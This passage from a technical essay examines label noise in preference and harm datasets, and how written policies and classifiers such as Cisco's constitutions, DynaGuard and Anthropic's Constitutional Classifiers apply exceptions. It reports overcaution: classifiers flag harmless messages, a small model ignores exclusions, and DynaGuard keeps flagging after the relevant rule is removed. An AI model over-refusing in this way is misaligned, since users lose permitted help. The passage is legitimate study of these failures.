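Nishimori and colleagues extend the proof to labellers who favour one position. If the order of the responses is random, an error rate of 10% when the first response is better and 30% when the second is better amounts to a uniform 20%. Their motivating example is a labeller who prefers GPT-4's answers to an older model's regardless of quality, but random order doesn't remove that bias because it depends on the response, not its position. The extension also doesn't help a harm classifier whose labellers are overcautious, because "harmful" and "harmless" can't be swapped the way two responses can.

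One test used pairs of handwritten digits in which the larger digit was usually labelled as the better one. Flipping 30% of the labels reduced accuracy from 89.8% to 66.2% for models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, but only from 91.2% to 80.9% for those trained with the sigmoid loss. The models trained for 100 epochs, which gave them ample time to memorise the training labels.

The gains were smaller for language models. Nishimori and colleagues trained a small Llama model directly on 20,000 preference pairs for one epoch, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether its responses were more helpful than reference responses. These are the win rates:

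| Loss | HH-RLHF, no added flips | HH-RLHF, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Label smoothing | 84.3% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 54.4% |
| Ray Chowdhury's correction | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss led the Bradley–Terry loss by 5.2 points when 40% of the labels were flipped, but it already led by 3.0 points with no added flips. Label smoothing and loss correction made almost no difference, although both used the true flip rate. This conflicts with Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, who report that their correction beat both the ordinary loss and smoothing. One possible reason is that the appendix to Nishimori and colleagues' paper gives the second term of the correction the wrong sign, which would turn the correction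 into a rescaled form of label smoothing. If the code has the same error, the experiment didn't test the correction.

### Where the proof fails

The proof needs one flip probability for all pairs. If the probability is ρ(x) for a pair x, the last line becomes

expected loss at x = (1 − 2ρ(x)) ℓ(z) + ρ(x)K

The factor 1 − 2ρ(x) now differs between pairs, so it acts as a weight on each one. If ρ(x) is below one half everywhere and the model is flexible enough to rank every pair correctly, the model with the lowest expected loss on the noisy labels still does so. A simpler model may be unable to rank every pair correctly, and the weights then affect which pairs it gets wrong.

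Suppose labellers err on 40% of the pairs in an exception and on no others. A model can fix either the 100 pairs in the exception or 30 ordinary pairs, but not both. With correct labels, fixing the exception is better. With the noisy labels, each pair in the exception has a weight of 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the exception counts as only 20 pairs against 30 ordinary ones, and training leaves it wrong. Where the error rate ρ(x) exceeds one half, the weight is negative and training favours the wrong answer. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out noise of this kind, and note that labellers probably err more when two responses are similar.

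The sigmoid loss also makes exceptions harder to learn. Its push on a pair equals the Bradley–Terry push multiplied by σ(z), the probability that the model gives to the label. When the general rule contradicts a label by a gap of 4, the push is 0.018 under the sigmoid loss, compared with 0.982 under Bradley–Terry. The smaller push is useful if the label is wrong, but it also means that the model will hardly learn from a label that correctly marks an exception.

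### Leaving labels out with optimal transport

Pan and colleagues designed a reward-model method, SelectiveRM (May 2026), for noise that varies between examples. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. The model learns from labels on single responses, and each training step works as follows:

1. A fixed language model turns each prompt and response into a vector, so that similar texts have vectors close together.
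2. The reward model predicts the label of every response in the batch.
3. For each label i and prediction j, the method computes the cost of matching them, which is the squared distance between the two texts plus the loss between the label and the prediction.
4. It finds the cheapest way to match a fixed share κ of the labels to predictions and leaves the rest unmatched.
5. The reward model trains on the matched labels only.

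The question about killing a zombie process, for example, is wrongly labelled harmful. If the model gives it and all similar questions a 5% probability of harm, matching its label to any of those predictions adds at least 0.95² ≈ 0.90 in squared loss. Matching the label to a "harmful" prediction on another topic also adds a large penalty, because the texts are far apart, so the label stays unmatched. The best κ was roughly one minus the noise rate, so a developer still needs to estimate how many labels are wrong.

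Pan and colleagues flipped labels in the training sets of HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF and tested on unaltered labels. The reward model was a small network that took the fixed vectors as input. On PKU-SafeRLHF, its mean squared error was 0.089 with ordinary training, 0.083 with forward correction, 0.062 with the best of the other methods and 0.057 with SelectiveRM. On UltraFeedback, SelectiveRM beat the best alternative by only 0.001.

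Most of the improvement came from leaving labels out. A version that dropped labels but ignored the distance between texts got down to 0.062 on PKU-SafeRLHF, while one that used the distance but matched every label got down to only 0.072.

The researchers also trained assistant models against these reward models. With Qwen2.5 7B, the safety score on the HarmBench benchmark rose from 0.727 with ordinary reward training to 0.745 with SelectiveRM. On another benchmark, FFT, it rose from 0.217 to 0.268. These scores measure only safety, so they wouldn't show whether the models also refused more harmless requests.

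SelectiveRM assumes that correct labels agree with the labels of similar texts, which is false for real exceptions. The method has a proven limit on its error, but the limit covers only the examples it keeps.

Even an exception with many correct labels can be at risk, because the matching takes place within a batch. The best batch size in the tests was 512. At that size, if an exception makes up 0.1% of the data, an example of it will be the only one of its kind in its batch about 60% of the time, even if the full dataset contains hundreds.

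### Rewriting labels during training

An earlier method, *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024), changed labels gradually instead of dropping them. The paper traced both overfitting and over-optimisation to comparisons that occur only a few times. In one example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the dataset compares the first response with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third response wins its comparison with probability 0.27. If it wins, the loss is lowest when its score is infinitely higher than the first's, and an assistant model trained against those scores will choose a response whose true reward is 0.

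In each epoch, iterative data smoothing trains the model on the current labels and then moves the labels towards the model's predictions. For a pair that labellers compared often, the model learns the right probability before the labels have moved far. For a rare pair, the prediction hardly changes, so the label drifts towards it. If each epoch moves a label one tenth of the way to the prediction and the prediction stays at 0.5, a label of 1 falls to 0.67 after ten epochs.

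Zhu and colleagues show that, for a simple table of scores, the method learns the true preferences for pairs with enough comparisons and largely ignores the rest. Feldman's argument for memorisation starts from the same long tail of rare cases but recommends fitting them. A label with a 73% chance of being right is worth following if the aim is to get the most rankings right. But Zhu and colleagues are concerned with what happens after an assistant model is optimised for the highest score, when one badly overrated response can outweigh many correct rankings. A score gap of 1 would correctly represent the 73% chance, but the problem arises when a single comparison is allowed to produce an unlimited gap.

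### Dropping, down-weighting or relabelling

Suppose a detector flags 100 preference pairs, of which 70 have wrong labels and 30 are correctly labelled exceptions. The table shows what remains in the training data after each treatment, assuming people who recheck the pairs are right 90% of the time.

| Treatment | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Labels on the exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all | 30 | 70 | 30 correct |
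| Count each as one fifth of a label | 6 | 14 | Equal to 6 correct |
| Drop all | 0 | 0 | None |
| Flip all automatically | 70 | 30 | 30 wrong |
| Have people recheck all | 90 | 10 | 27 correct, 3 wrong |

Automatically flipping flagged labels produces more correct labels than any other treatment without human review, but it also does the most damage to exceptions. An assistant model can therefore improve on average after flipping, as in the *RLTHF* experiment on HH-RLHF, while getting worse on rare cases. Dropping flagged labels is safer when nobody knows which ones are right, but the model then applies the general rule to the exceptions.

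Down-weighting keeps some of the information, but not every weighting scheme limits the effect of flipped labels. Dr. DPO, for example, gives less weight to pairs with a high loss, but *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves that a flipped pair can still influence the trained model, however strongly the model's own scores contradict the label.

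Comparisons of cleaning methods have not found one that works best in general. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of these methods for preference data, found that their effectiveness varied with the dataset, the model and the training algorithm. Nobody knows which original labels were wrong, so the benchmark scores each method by the resulting assistant model and can't count how many correct labels the method removed.

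The most impressive result for data repair comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a dataset of 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated. People checked labels in the first stage, and language models guided by that work then judged the rest. Reward models trained on the data led seven benchmarks at the time, and one with 1.7 billion parameters scored higher on average than the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model. In the paper's own comparisons, both the data and the curation contributed to the gains, though the benchmark averages could hide the loss of rare exceptions.

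### How filtering can erase an exception

The invented dataset described earlier has 10,000 labels, of which 400 are wrong and spread evenly, and 100 of its prompts belong to a real exception to the general rule. Of the 100 labels on the exception, 96 are correct and contradict the rule, while 4 are wrong and agree with it. Among the other 9,900 labels, 396 are wrong and contradict the rule.

A filter that removes every label contradicting the rule deletes the 396 mistakes along with the 96 correct labels on the exception. It keeps the 4 wrong labels on the exception because they agree with the rule. Label accuracy rises from 96% to 99.96%, yet every remaining label on the exception is wrong. If the developer filters the test set in the same way, the classifier will appear nearly perfect.

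Reviewing a random sample of the deleted labels would reveal the problem here, since about one in five was correct. If the exception were rarer, the sample might contain no examples of it. A developer who knows of an exception can exempt those prompts from the filter and have specialists check their labels, but that doesn't protect exceptions nobody has thought of.

### When more data is enough

If flips are random, collecting more labels can replace all these methods. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study a model that learns to tell two clusters of examples apart during a short period of training. To keep the error low, the number of examples has to grow at least in proportion to

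1 / [ γ² (1 − 2ε)² ]

apart from logarithmic factors, where γ measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated. Raising the flip rate from 0 to 20% multiplies the requirement by 2.8, and raising it to 40% multiplies it by 25. Halving γ multiplies it by four.

Im and Li then trained language models on questions about an AI's attitudes and flipped up to half the labels. For "willingness to make acausal trades" (deals between agents that can't communicate), the model's internal vectors for the two answers were far apart, and accuracy began to fall only at a high flip rate. For "desire to remove safety precautions", the vectors were closer together and accuracy began to fall sooner. An instruction-tuned model separated the answers better than its base model did and was more robust to flipped labels. More data is therefore most useful where the language model already represents the distinction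 clearly, and it is less likely to do so for an obscure exception.

Im and Li expect their result to hold when the flip rate varies between examples, with the average rate in place of ε. That can't be right when the errors are concentrated on an exception, because the average rate can be low even if most labels are wrong for a small group of prompts.

The largest recent test under noise is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true standard and had it compare pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, up to 300,000 pairs in all. They trained smaller reward models on the labels and measured the highest true score that optimisation against each one could reach. The gain over the original assistant model followed

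gain ≈ a + b √(log M)

where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. Progress along this curve is slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. The accompanying theory also implies that the KL divergence developers allow should grow in proportion to log M. A larger allowance risks over-optimisation, and a smaller one wastes some of the data.

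In the noisy version, Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. The trend persisted, but for the smallest reward model with best-of-n sampling, the curve explained 95.1% of the variation, down from 99.2%, and a curve in log M fitted equally well. They didn't repeat the noisy test with their largest reward model. A good fit shows only that the curve kept its shape, so the flipped labels may still have lowered the scores.

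This kind of noise is unusually mild, even though it varies between pairs. If the true scores differ by 0.1, the label is wrong 48% of the time, but the worse response is nearly as good as the better one. If they differ by 4, the label is wrong 2% of the time. The chance of a wrong label is always below one half, so enough comparisons will reveal the right ranking, which isn't true when most labellers share a mistake.

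## How many exceptions a written harm policy can carry

Corrected losses and filters leave a model to infer exceptions from labelled examples. Policy writers can instead state each exception as a clause in a written policy, which a language model then applies to screen messages or label training data for another classifier. Adding a clause takes minutes, so exceptions accumulate easily.

Published advice on how long a written harm policy should be seems to conflict. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, for a model that labels content under whatever policy it receives, puts the best length at 400 to 600 tokens and says that about 10,000 can still work. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes the documents they use at Cisco, where the definition of harassment alone runs to over 300 lines.

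If stating an exception takes 30 tokens, ten exceptions fill half of a 600-token policy, while a 10,000-token policy has room for about 300. OpenAI attributes its figure to early testing and doesn't report results for different policy lengths. It warns that a policy can be too short to settle cases or so long that it confuses the model. It also warns that each additional policy in the same prompt causes a small but meaningful loss of accuracy. It advises writers to avoid words such as "usually", to say which rule takes precedence when rules conflict, and to send ambiguous cases to a person.

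### How Cisco builds a long policy

Berlin and Swanda use their long policies, which they call constitutions, to label data for training and testing other classifiers. Under the harassment constitution, a conversation counts as harassment only if it involves a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. The document then lists what each element includes and excludes, distinguishes harassment from neighbouring categories, and gives worked examples and rulings on edge cases.

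Each conversation gets an intent label, which records whether someone tried to cause or obtain harm, and a content label, which records whether harmful material appeared. A user who asks for a defamatory message about a coworker has harassing intent even if the assistant model refuses. A summary of an abusive forum thread may contain harassing content, although the user who asked for it has no such intent.

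The first version of a constitution merges a public description, the labellers' workbook and the prompt of an existing classifier. These sources sometimes contradict each other, for example on whether criticising a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment, and the team has to choose. Later rulings come from a repeated procedure:

1. Language models from different companies label the same conversations under the constitution.
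2. An AI agent traces each disagreement to the section that failed to settle it and drafts a change.
3. A person accepts, edits or rejects the change.
4. The models label the conversations again to check that the change settled the disagreement and broke nothing else.

### Six definitions and two kinds of rater

To measure how much the definition matters, Berlin and Swanda had GPT-5.4 label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, under six definitions each of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. For each category, four definitions came from the published taxonomies of OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 3, AILuminate and AEGIS. The fifth was Cisco's own one-paragraph definition, and the sixth was the constitution. Four people also labelled the conversations after reading the full constitution.

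Any two sets of labels for hate speech differed on 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000, because most definitions capture the category in a sentence. For non-violent crime, which ranges from copyright infringement to drug manufacture and hacking, they differed on 209 to 587 per 1,000. A broad category therefore needs far more rulings than a narrow one, and a single length limit for all categories makes little sense.

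The next comparison is between raters instead of definitions. Three people and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) applied the same constitution, and the table gives the number of conversations per 1,000 on which each group was not unanimous about intent.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

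Berlin and Swanda conclude that people cannot hold a document this detailed in working memory and so fall back on intuition. The figures for harassment and hate speech hardly support this, because the gap is about two conversations out of 392 for harassment and four for hate speech.

The gap for non-violent crime is large, at about 118 conversations for people and 33 for models, but much of it may come from how the annotators labeled piracy. The constitution lists piracy as a crime, yet three of the four annotators did not flag a question about downloading a copyrighted film for free, and the paper counts 100 similar cases. If the annotator who did flag them was one of the three in the comparison, piracy could account for most of the 118. The piracy clause is short and easy to remember, so reminding the annotators of it might have closed much of the gap.

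The models judged one category at a time, while annotators often filed a conversation under a related category, such as financial harm, and left non-violent crime blank. Berlin and Swanda acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the models' consistency from the advantage of seeing the whole document for each decision.

### Where the 57-fold reduction comes from

A second test used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For each category, Berlin and Swanda took 200 conversations that their production system had flagged as possibly harmful and 1,000 that it had classified as harmless. Six models labelled each conversation twice, once under the one-paragraph definition and once under the constitution. The table shows how many conversations per 1,000 each of the other five models labelled differently from Claude Opus 4.6 on intent. The first number in each cell is for the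 paragraph and the second is for the constitution.

| Model | Harassment | Non-violent crime | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5, 0.7 | 6.2, 1.4 | 1.5, 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1, 1.0 | 10.1, 1.6 | 2.7, 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9, 0.4 | 7.2, 2.8 | 2.9, 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4, 5.9 | 19.2, 5.1 | 5.6, 2.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 15.3, 2.8 | 11.5, 1.8 | 1.9, 0.9 |

Disagreement fell in every cell. The largest reduction was 57-fold, for GPT-5.4 Mini on harassment, but that figure is uncertain because the 0.4 it depends on has a margin of error of 0.3. Elsewhere the reduction was often two- to sixfold, and some of the confidence intervals overlap.

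The weighting explains what the models stopped disagreeing about. Only 0.88% of real traffic is suspected harassment, so the study scales the 200 suspected conversations down to that share:

weight of one suspected conversation = 0.0088 × 1,000 / 200 = 0.044 per 1,000

weight of one other conversation = 0.9912 × 1,000 / 1,000 = 0.99 per 1,000

A rate of 0.4 therefore means that Mini and Opus agreed on all 1,000 conversations that the production system classified as harmless and disagreed on about nine of the 200 suspected ones. Disagreement on all 200 would have added only 8.8 to the rate, so at least 15 of the disagreements behind the original 22.9 must have involved conversations classified as harmless. The constitution mostly stopped one model or the other from flagging ordinary conversations, which is useful for a filter. The headline number is much weaker evidence about difficult cases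 of harassment.

Agreement can also rise because the models flag less, since two models that never flag anything agree perfectly. Under the harassment constitution, models should flag a conversation only when all three elements are unambiguously present, and should not flag fiction without a real target or hostility towards an AI system. Berlin and Swanda caution that some samples contained few positive cases, as few as 16 for harassment under the constitution.

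Agreement between models, like agreement between human labellers, doesn't show that the standard is right. Berlin and Swanda try to limit shared errors by using models from three companies, since models from one family tend to have the same biases. Models from different companies may still have learned similar biases from similar data. The paper also reports that the models' labels matched human experts' verdicts more closely under the constitution than under any shorter definition. This is stronger evidence than agreement between models, but in the published examples the reviewer's standard is the constitution itself, so the result shows only that the models applied the constitution well.

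These results conflict with OpenAI's advice less than they first appear to. The Cisco paragraph on harassment is about 60 words, far shorter than 400 tokens, and the study tested no definition of 400 to 600 tokens. The improvement might have come from the first few hundred tokens, but Berlin and Swanda did not test which parts of a constitution contribute most. Still, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the model that OpenAI's guide was written for, agreed with Opus more often under the longer constitution than under the paragraph in all three categories.

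### Models that skip the exclusions

A long policy only works if the model can apply it. GPT-5.4 Mini's results were close to GPT-5.4's in most categories, but those of the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano were not. In 93% of the cases where Nano and Opus disagreed on whether a conversation had harmful intent or content, Nano was the one that flagged it. Nano matched harmful keywords but did not apply the exclusions that followed them. For example, it treated fictional characters as real targets and discussions of stereotypes as hate speech.

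A weak model can therefore apply the general rule and miss the exceptions. For such a model, a policy with fifty exclusions may work much like one with five. The constitution still reduced Nano's disagreement on harassment from 40.4 to 5.9 per 1,000, but the reduced rate was about six times that of GPT-5.4.

The stronger models, Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, still disagreed 191 times across the two labels, and a manual check of a random sample found that most of the cases were ambiguous. The models typically cited real but different clauses. In more than 20 disagreements, one model applied a rule about the presence of slurs while another applied an exclusion for educational use. Over 30 disagreements involved role-play about real people.

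The possible conflicts grow faster than the list of clauses. With n clauses, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2

Each new exception can conflict with any clause already in the policy. Ten clauses make 45 pairs that could conflict and fifty make 1,225, though most pairs will never apply to the same conversation. OpenAI's advice to state which rule takes precedence is therefore more important for a long policy, but in some conflicts the right choice isn't obvious. For instance, the constitution lists questions about how people pirate software as informational, and models gave different answers on whether the same reasoning covers a question about how people smoke methamphetamine.

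Berlin and Swanda warn that current models may not be able to apply some constitutions faithfully, particularly as exception lists grow, and that the same model can label a borderline case differently from one run to the next. Their tests therefore support long policies for strong models but don't show how long a policy can get before it stops helping.

### Patching as a form of fitting

Each disagreement that the Cisco team investigates becomes a permanent ruling in the written policy. This resembles training a flexible model, except that the policy changes instead of the weights. Testing a new clause on the conversations that prompted it measures training error, and a sufficiently specific clause can fix any single case. Under a description-length penalty, a long clause would have to correct dozens of labels to justify its length, but this procedure can add one after a single disagreement.

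The clause has a reasonable defence, because under prescriptive labelling a ruling on an unsettled case defines the correct label and so can't be a labelling mistake in the usual sense. The person who approves the ruling also knows the reason for it, whereas a classifier that memorises one example learns only its label. But the clause will also apply to conversations nobody considered when writing it, and only new data can show whether it works well on them.

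Berlin and Swanda address the concern about overfitting by testing on held-out data. They refined the constitutions on customer data and other public datasets, and kept HarmBench and WildChat for evaluation. On HarmBench, the first harassment constitution had an F1 score of 0.47 against the human labels, and version 1.5 reached 0.65. The changes between these versions were narrow. Under one, threats quoted in news reports or moderation work don't count as harmful content. Under another, a user who supplies a threat and asks the model to improve it does have harmful intent.

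The published error rates imply roughly these counts:

| Version | Harassment caught | Harassment missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 14 | 26 | 6 | 0.47 |
| 1.5 | 21 | 19 | 4 | 0.65 |

The improvement is about nine conversations out of 392. Patches that fit only the cases they were written for would not have produced it, but the sample is small. Version 1.5 still missed nearly half of what people called harassment.

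The errors of version 1.0 also show that consistent labels can be incorrect. Of its 26 misses, 17 were requests to fabricate defamatory claims about named politicians, because the document excluded political criticism of public figures. Another six had generic targets, such as a request to "bully a child". All four annotators had labelled those 23 conversations as harassment, so models could have agreed perfectly on the exclusion and still contradicted every annotator. Berlin and Swanda analysed these misses in detail. Unless they did so after finishing the patches, HarmBench is a less strict held-out test than one whose errors nobody had examined.

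Comparing models' judgments reveals a gap in the constitution only when the models interpret it differently. One HarmBench prompt asked for an article arguing that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was grossly inflated. The constitution didn't mention genocide denial, and one of the four annotators flagged the prompt as hate speech. If all the models had resolved that gap the same way, the comparison would not have revealed it. Berlin and Swanda concede that cross-model disagreement may miss rare cases, and that the proposed patches still sometimes mislead reviewers.

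### Many policies in one prompt

A deployed classifier usually has to apply several policies at once. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the results of an internal test in which each prompt contained multiple policies. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy |
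|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the further training | 32.5% |

These figures understate how accurately a model applies each policy. If a model were right about each policy independently with probability p, it would get all k policies right with probability pᵏ. With ten policies, 46.3% corresponds to 92.6% on each one. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so the true rate per policy could be higher or lower. The scoring still reflects a real problem, because one wrongly applied policy is enough to block a harmless message.

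The number of rules alone doesn't determine how hard a policy is to apply. *AdaGuard* (2026), which presents classifiers trained to accept user-defined policies, reports that its 8-billion-parameter model labelled 88.4% of cases correctly with policies of 51 to 100 rules and identified the exact set of broken rules in 77.2%. GPT-5.5 did so in 54.0% of cases on the easiest level of the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, where policies average only about 16 rules. The two tests use different data, and the AdaGuard model was tested on its developers' own benchmark, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, each case breaks 5.5 to 6.8 rules on average, which gives a model more chances to miss one. The benchmark's second level adds about 13 exceptions and conditional rules to each policy.

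Labelled examples remain a strong alternative to written clauses. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard reasoning directly from a policy, and suggests training a dedicated classifier for more complex risks. For a common exception, a few hundred good examples may therefore work better than a carefully worded paragraph. A written clause works better when the exception is new or rare, or when the rule changes often.

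### Deleting the rule that a message breaks

A classifier given a policy may reach its verdict without using the relevant clause. To test this, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took conversations that broke one or more rules and removed only those rules from the policy, which changes the correct label from unsafe to safe.

When no remaining rule was supposed to prohibit a conversation, Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose language model, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned step by step first. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers had trained specifically to apply written policies, did so in only 36% and kept flagging the conversation in the rest.

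Some of those verdicts might be defensible if another rule also covered the conversation, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B did far better on the same test. Its F1 score with the full policy (55.1%) was almost the same as DynaGuard's (56.6%), so better detection of violations alone does not explain DynaGuard's failures.

When Li and colleagues removed the entire policy, all three models labelled nearly everything safe. DynaGuard evidently needs a policy in the prompt to flag content, but that policy doesn't have to contain the relevant rule. Li and colleagues suggest that specialised training eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. They tested only one specialised classifier, so the problem may be DynaGuard's training rather than specialisation in general.

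A classifier that keeps flagging messages after a whole rule is deleted is unlikely to apply an exception, which removes only some of the rule's cases. The policy writer might add ten exceptions, see that overall accuracy is unchanged, and never learn that the classifier isn't applying them.

Changing the order of the rules, but not their content, also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy, which was 81.7% with the original order and averaged 74.2% over three orderings. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B stayed at about 77%.

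*SingGuard* (2026) describes a remedy in which the model trains on the same content under different policies, such as the full set of rules, a subset, or a single rule that may be irrelevant, with the correct label recomputed for each policy. A model that has memorised "this kind of text is unsafe" then gets many examples wrong. This works like the paired prompts about killing people and killing Python processes, except that here the policy changes instead of the message.

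### Moving an exception without changing it

Even models that use the policy can be sensitive to its layout. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested language models that judge whether an AI agent's recorded actions comply with a safety policy. In one test, they moved exceptions from the middle of the rules to a separate section at the start. Three annotators had to agree that each rewritten policy kept its meaning in six respects, including its scope and exceptions.

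Models sometimes give different verdicts on the same prompt, so Weng and colleagues first measured how often this happened and subtracted that rate. For comparison, they also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts.

| Model | Verdicts that changed with an identical prompt | Additional changes after moving exceptions | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
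|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6.8% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Nearly all the verdict changes in the last column went from unsafe to safe, as they should, so these models do respond to a policy's content. In Weng and colleagues' own figures, real changes to the policy altered at least five times as many verdicts as meaningless ones, which doesn't support their claim that the models react to both with comparable strength.

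Moving exceptions is still a serious problem for anyone adding a new one. Suppose a new clause should change 1% of verdicts, but inserting it means reorganising the section, which alone might change 6% with a model such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Comparing all verdicts before and after would mostly measure the effect of the reorganisation. The writer would need to test the new clause on prompts it covers and similar prompts it doesn't, running each several times.

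More capable models seem to be more stable. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model in the test, changed no more verdicts after the move than when it was given the same prompt again. Weng and colleagues classify 31% of its changed verdicts as unreasonable because they occurred on clear cases, but those changes could be ordinary run-to-run variation. The tests used two base policies and no documents with hundreds of clauses, so they don't show whether a strong model stays stable with a policy as long as Cisco's.

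### Listing what is harmless

A policy can state its exceptions by describing permitted content directly, instead of writing "flag this, except when". OpenAI's example policy on dangerous activities for teenagers starts with five kinds of allowed content, and one of its examples is a question about why a viral medicine challenge is dangerous. Listing allowed content gives the model a description to match, so it doesn't have to work out what a prohibition still covers after each exception.

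Anthropic uses this approach on a larger scale in its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a written policy that lists harmful and harmless categories. The version for chemical weapons prohibits help with acquiring restricted chemicals, for example. Its harmless list covers more than twenty ordinary chemistry topics, including common medicines, cooking, cleaning products, fireworks and perfume, along with many subjects unrelated to chemistry. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), written for general readers, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

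A language model uses these lists to generate training examples in every category, and the classifiers learn from the examples. The classifiers don't read the lists when they screen a conversation, so the number of permitted categories isn't limited by how much text a model can apply at once. But, as with other fixed-category classifiers, changing the lists means retraining.

Sharma and colleagues call the harmless categories essential for limiting unnecessary refusals. An early prototype refused too many harmless requests, so they greatly expanded the harmless list, adjusted the thresholds and made the training examples more varied. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the improved classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. According to Anthropic, the increase was not statistically significant. Because several things changed at once, the result doesn't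 show how much the longer list contributed.

The subject of the policy also matters. A version built with the same methods for a different set of weapons-related topics had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on real traffic. Even with the chemical-weapons version, refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions, which are closest to the prohibited categories.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second generation had a lower refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic, or one in 2,000. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the same figure for harmless queries during one month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and calls it an 87% drop. The drop is measured from the earlier 0.38%, but that figure was an increase over an unguarded model in a small sample, while 0.05% is a rate in live use.

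Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a change in procedure. A first classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange, and a more accurate one decides the suspicious cases, so a false alarm at the first stage no longer causes a refusal. The second classifier also evaluates the question and answer together. Some apparent exceptions don't need their own clause once a classifier has enough context to identify what the user is asking for.

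## Whether a simpler account of harm is a truer one

A complexity penalty often helps a model predict new labels. It is tempting to conclude that the simpler model is also closer to the truth about harm. The argument for this has three premises:

1. People's judgements of harm contain errors.
2. The errors are irregular, so no short rule can state them.
3. The correct standard is regular, and a short description can state it.

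If all three conditions hold, a penalised model learns the standard without the errors, so it matches the standard more closely than the judgements do. This happened in the earlier example, where a model that treated a hundred similar preference pairs alike ranked all of them correctly, although ten of their training labels were flipped.

Judgements of harm contain errors, since the same labeller may label one item differently on different days. Hanson (2002), in *Why health is not special*, compares moral principles to curves drawn through data points and concludes that the more error people expect in their intuitions, the simpler and less dependent on context their principles should be. This agrees with the earlier description-length calculations, in which a clause had to fix more mistakes to justify its length when the labels were noisier. Hanson adds that this preference for simplicity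 "might, but need not" lead to a very general principle such as utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on total well-being.

Hanson's subtitle, however, refers to errors in *evolved* intuitions, which are systematic and which most people would probably share. Hanson proposes giving less weight to whole regions of suspect data and extending the curve across them from data elsewhere. A developer who distrusts every label on nurses' questions about lethal doses could apply the general rule to those questions instead. That might remove a shared error, but it would also remove any real exception, and the developer must already know which region to distrust.

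### Biases that a short rule can state

A reward model can represent a preference for longer responses with a single weight on length, and a harm classifier can represent suspicion of a group with one clause that flags the group's name. Both biases take few bits to encode, even if they distort many labels.

In an invented example, 1,000 messages name a minority group. Of these, 850 attack the group and 150 are harmless. Labellers get 120 messages wrong, either at random or because they distrust the group and mark harmless messages as harmful.

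| | Random mistakes | Mistakes from distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 880 | 880 |
| Labels that contradict the short rule, "flag any mention of the group" | 234 | 30 |
| Labels that contradict the longer, correct rule, "flag attacks on the group" | 120 | 120 |
| Messages that the short rule classifies correctly | 850 | 850 |

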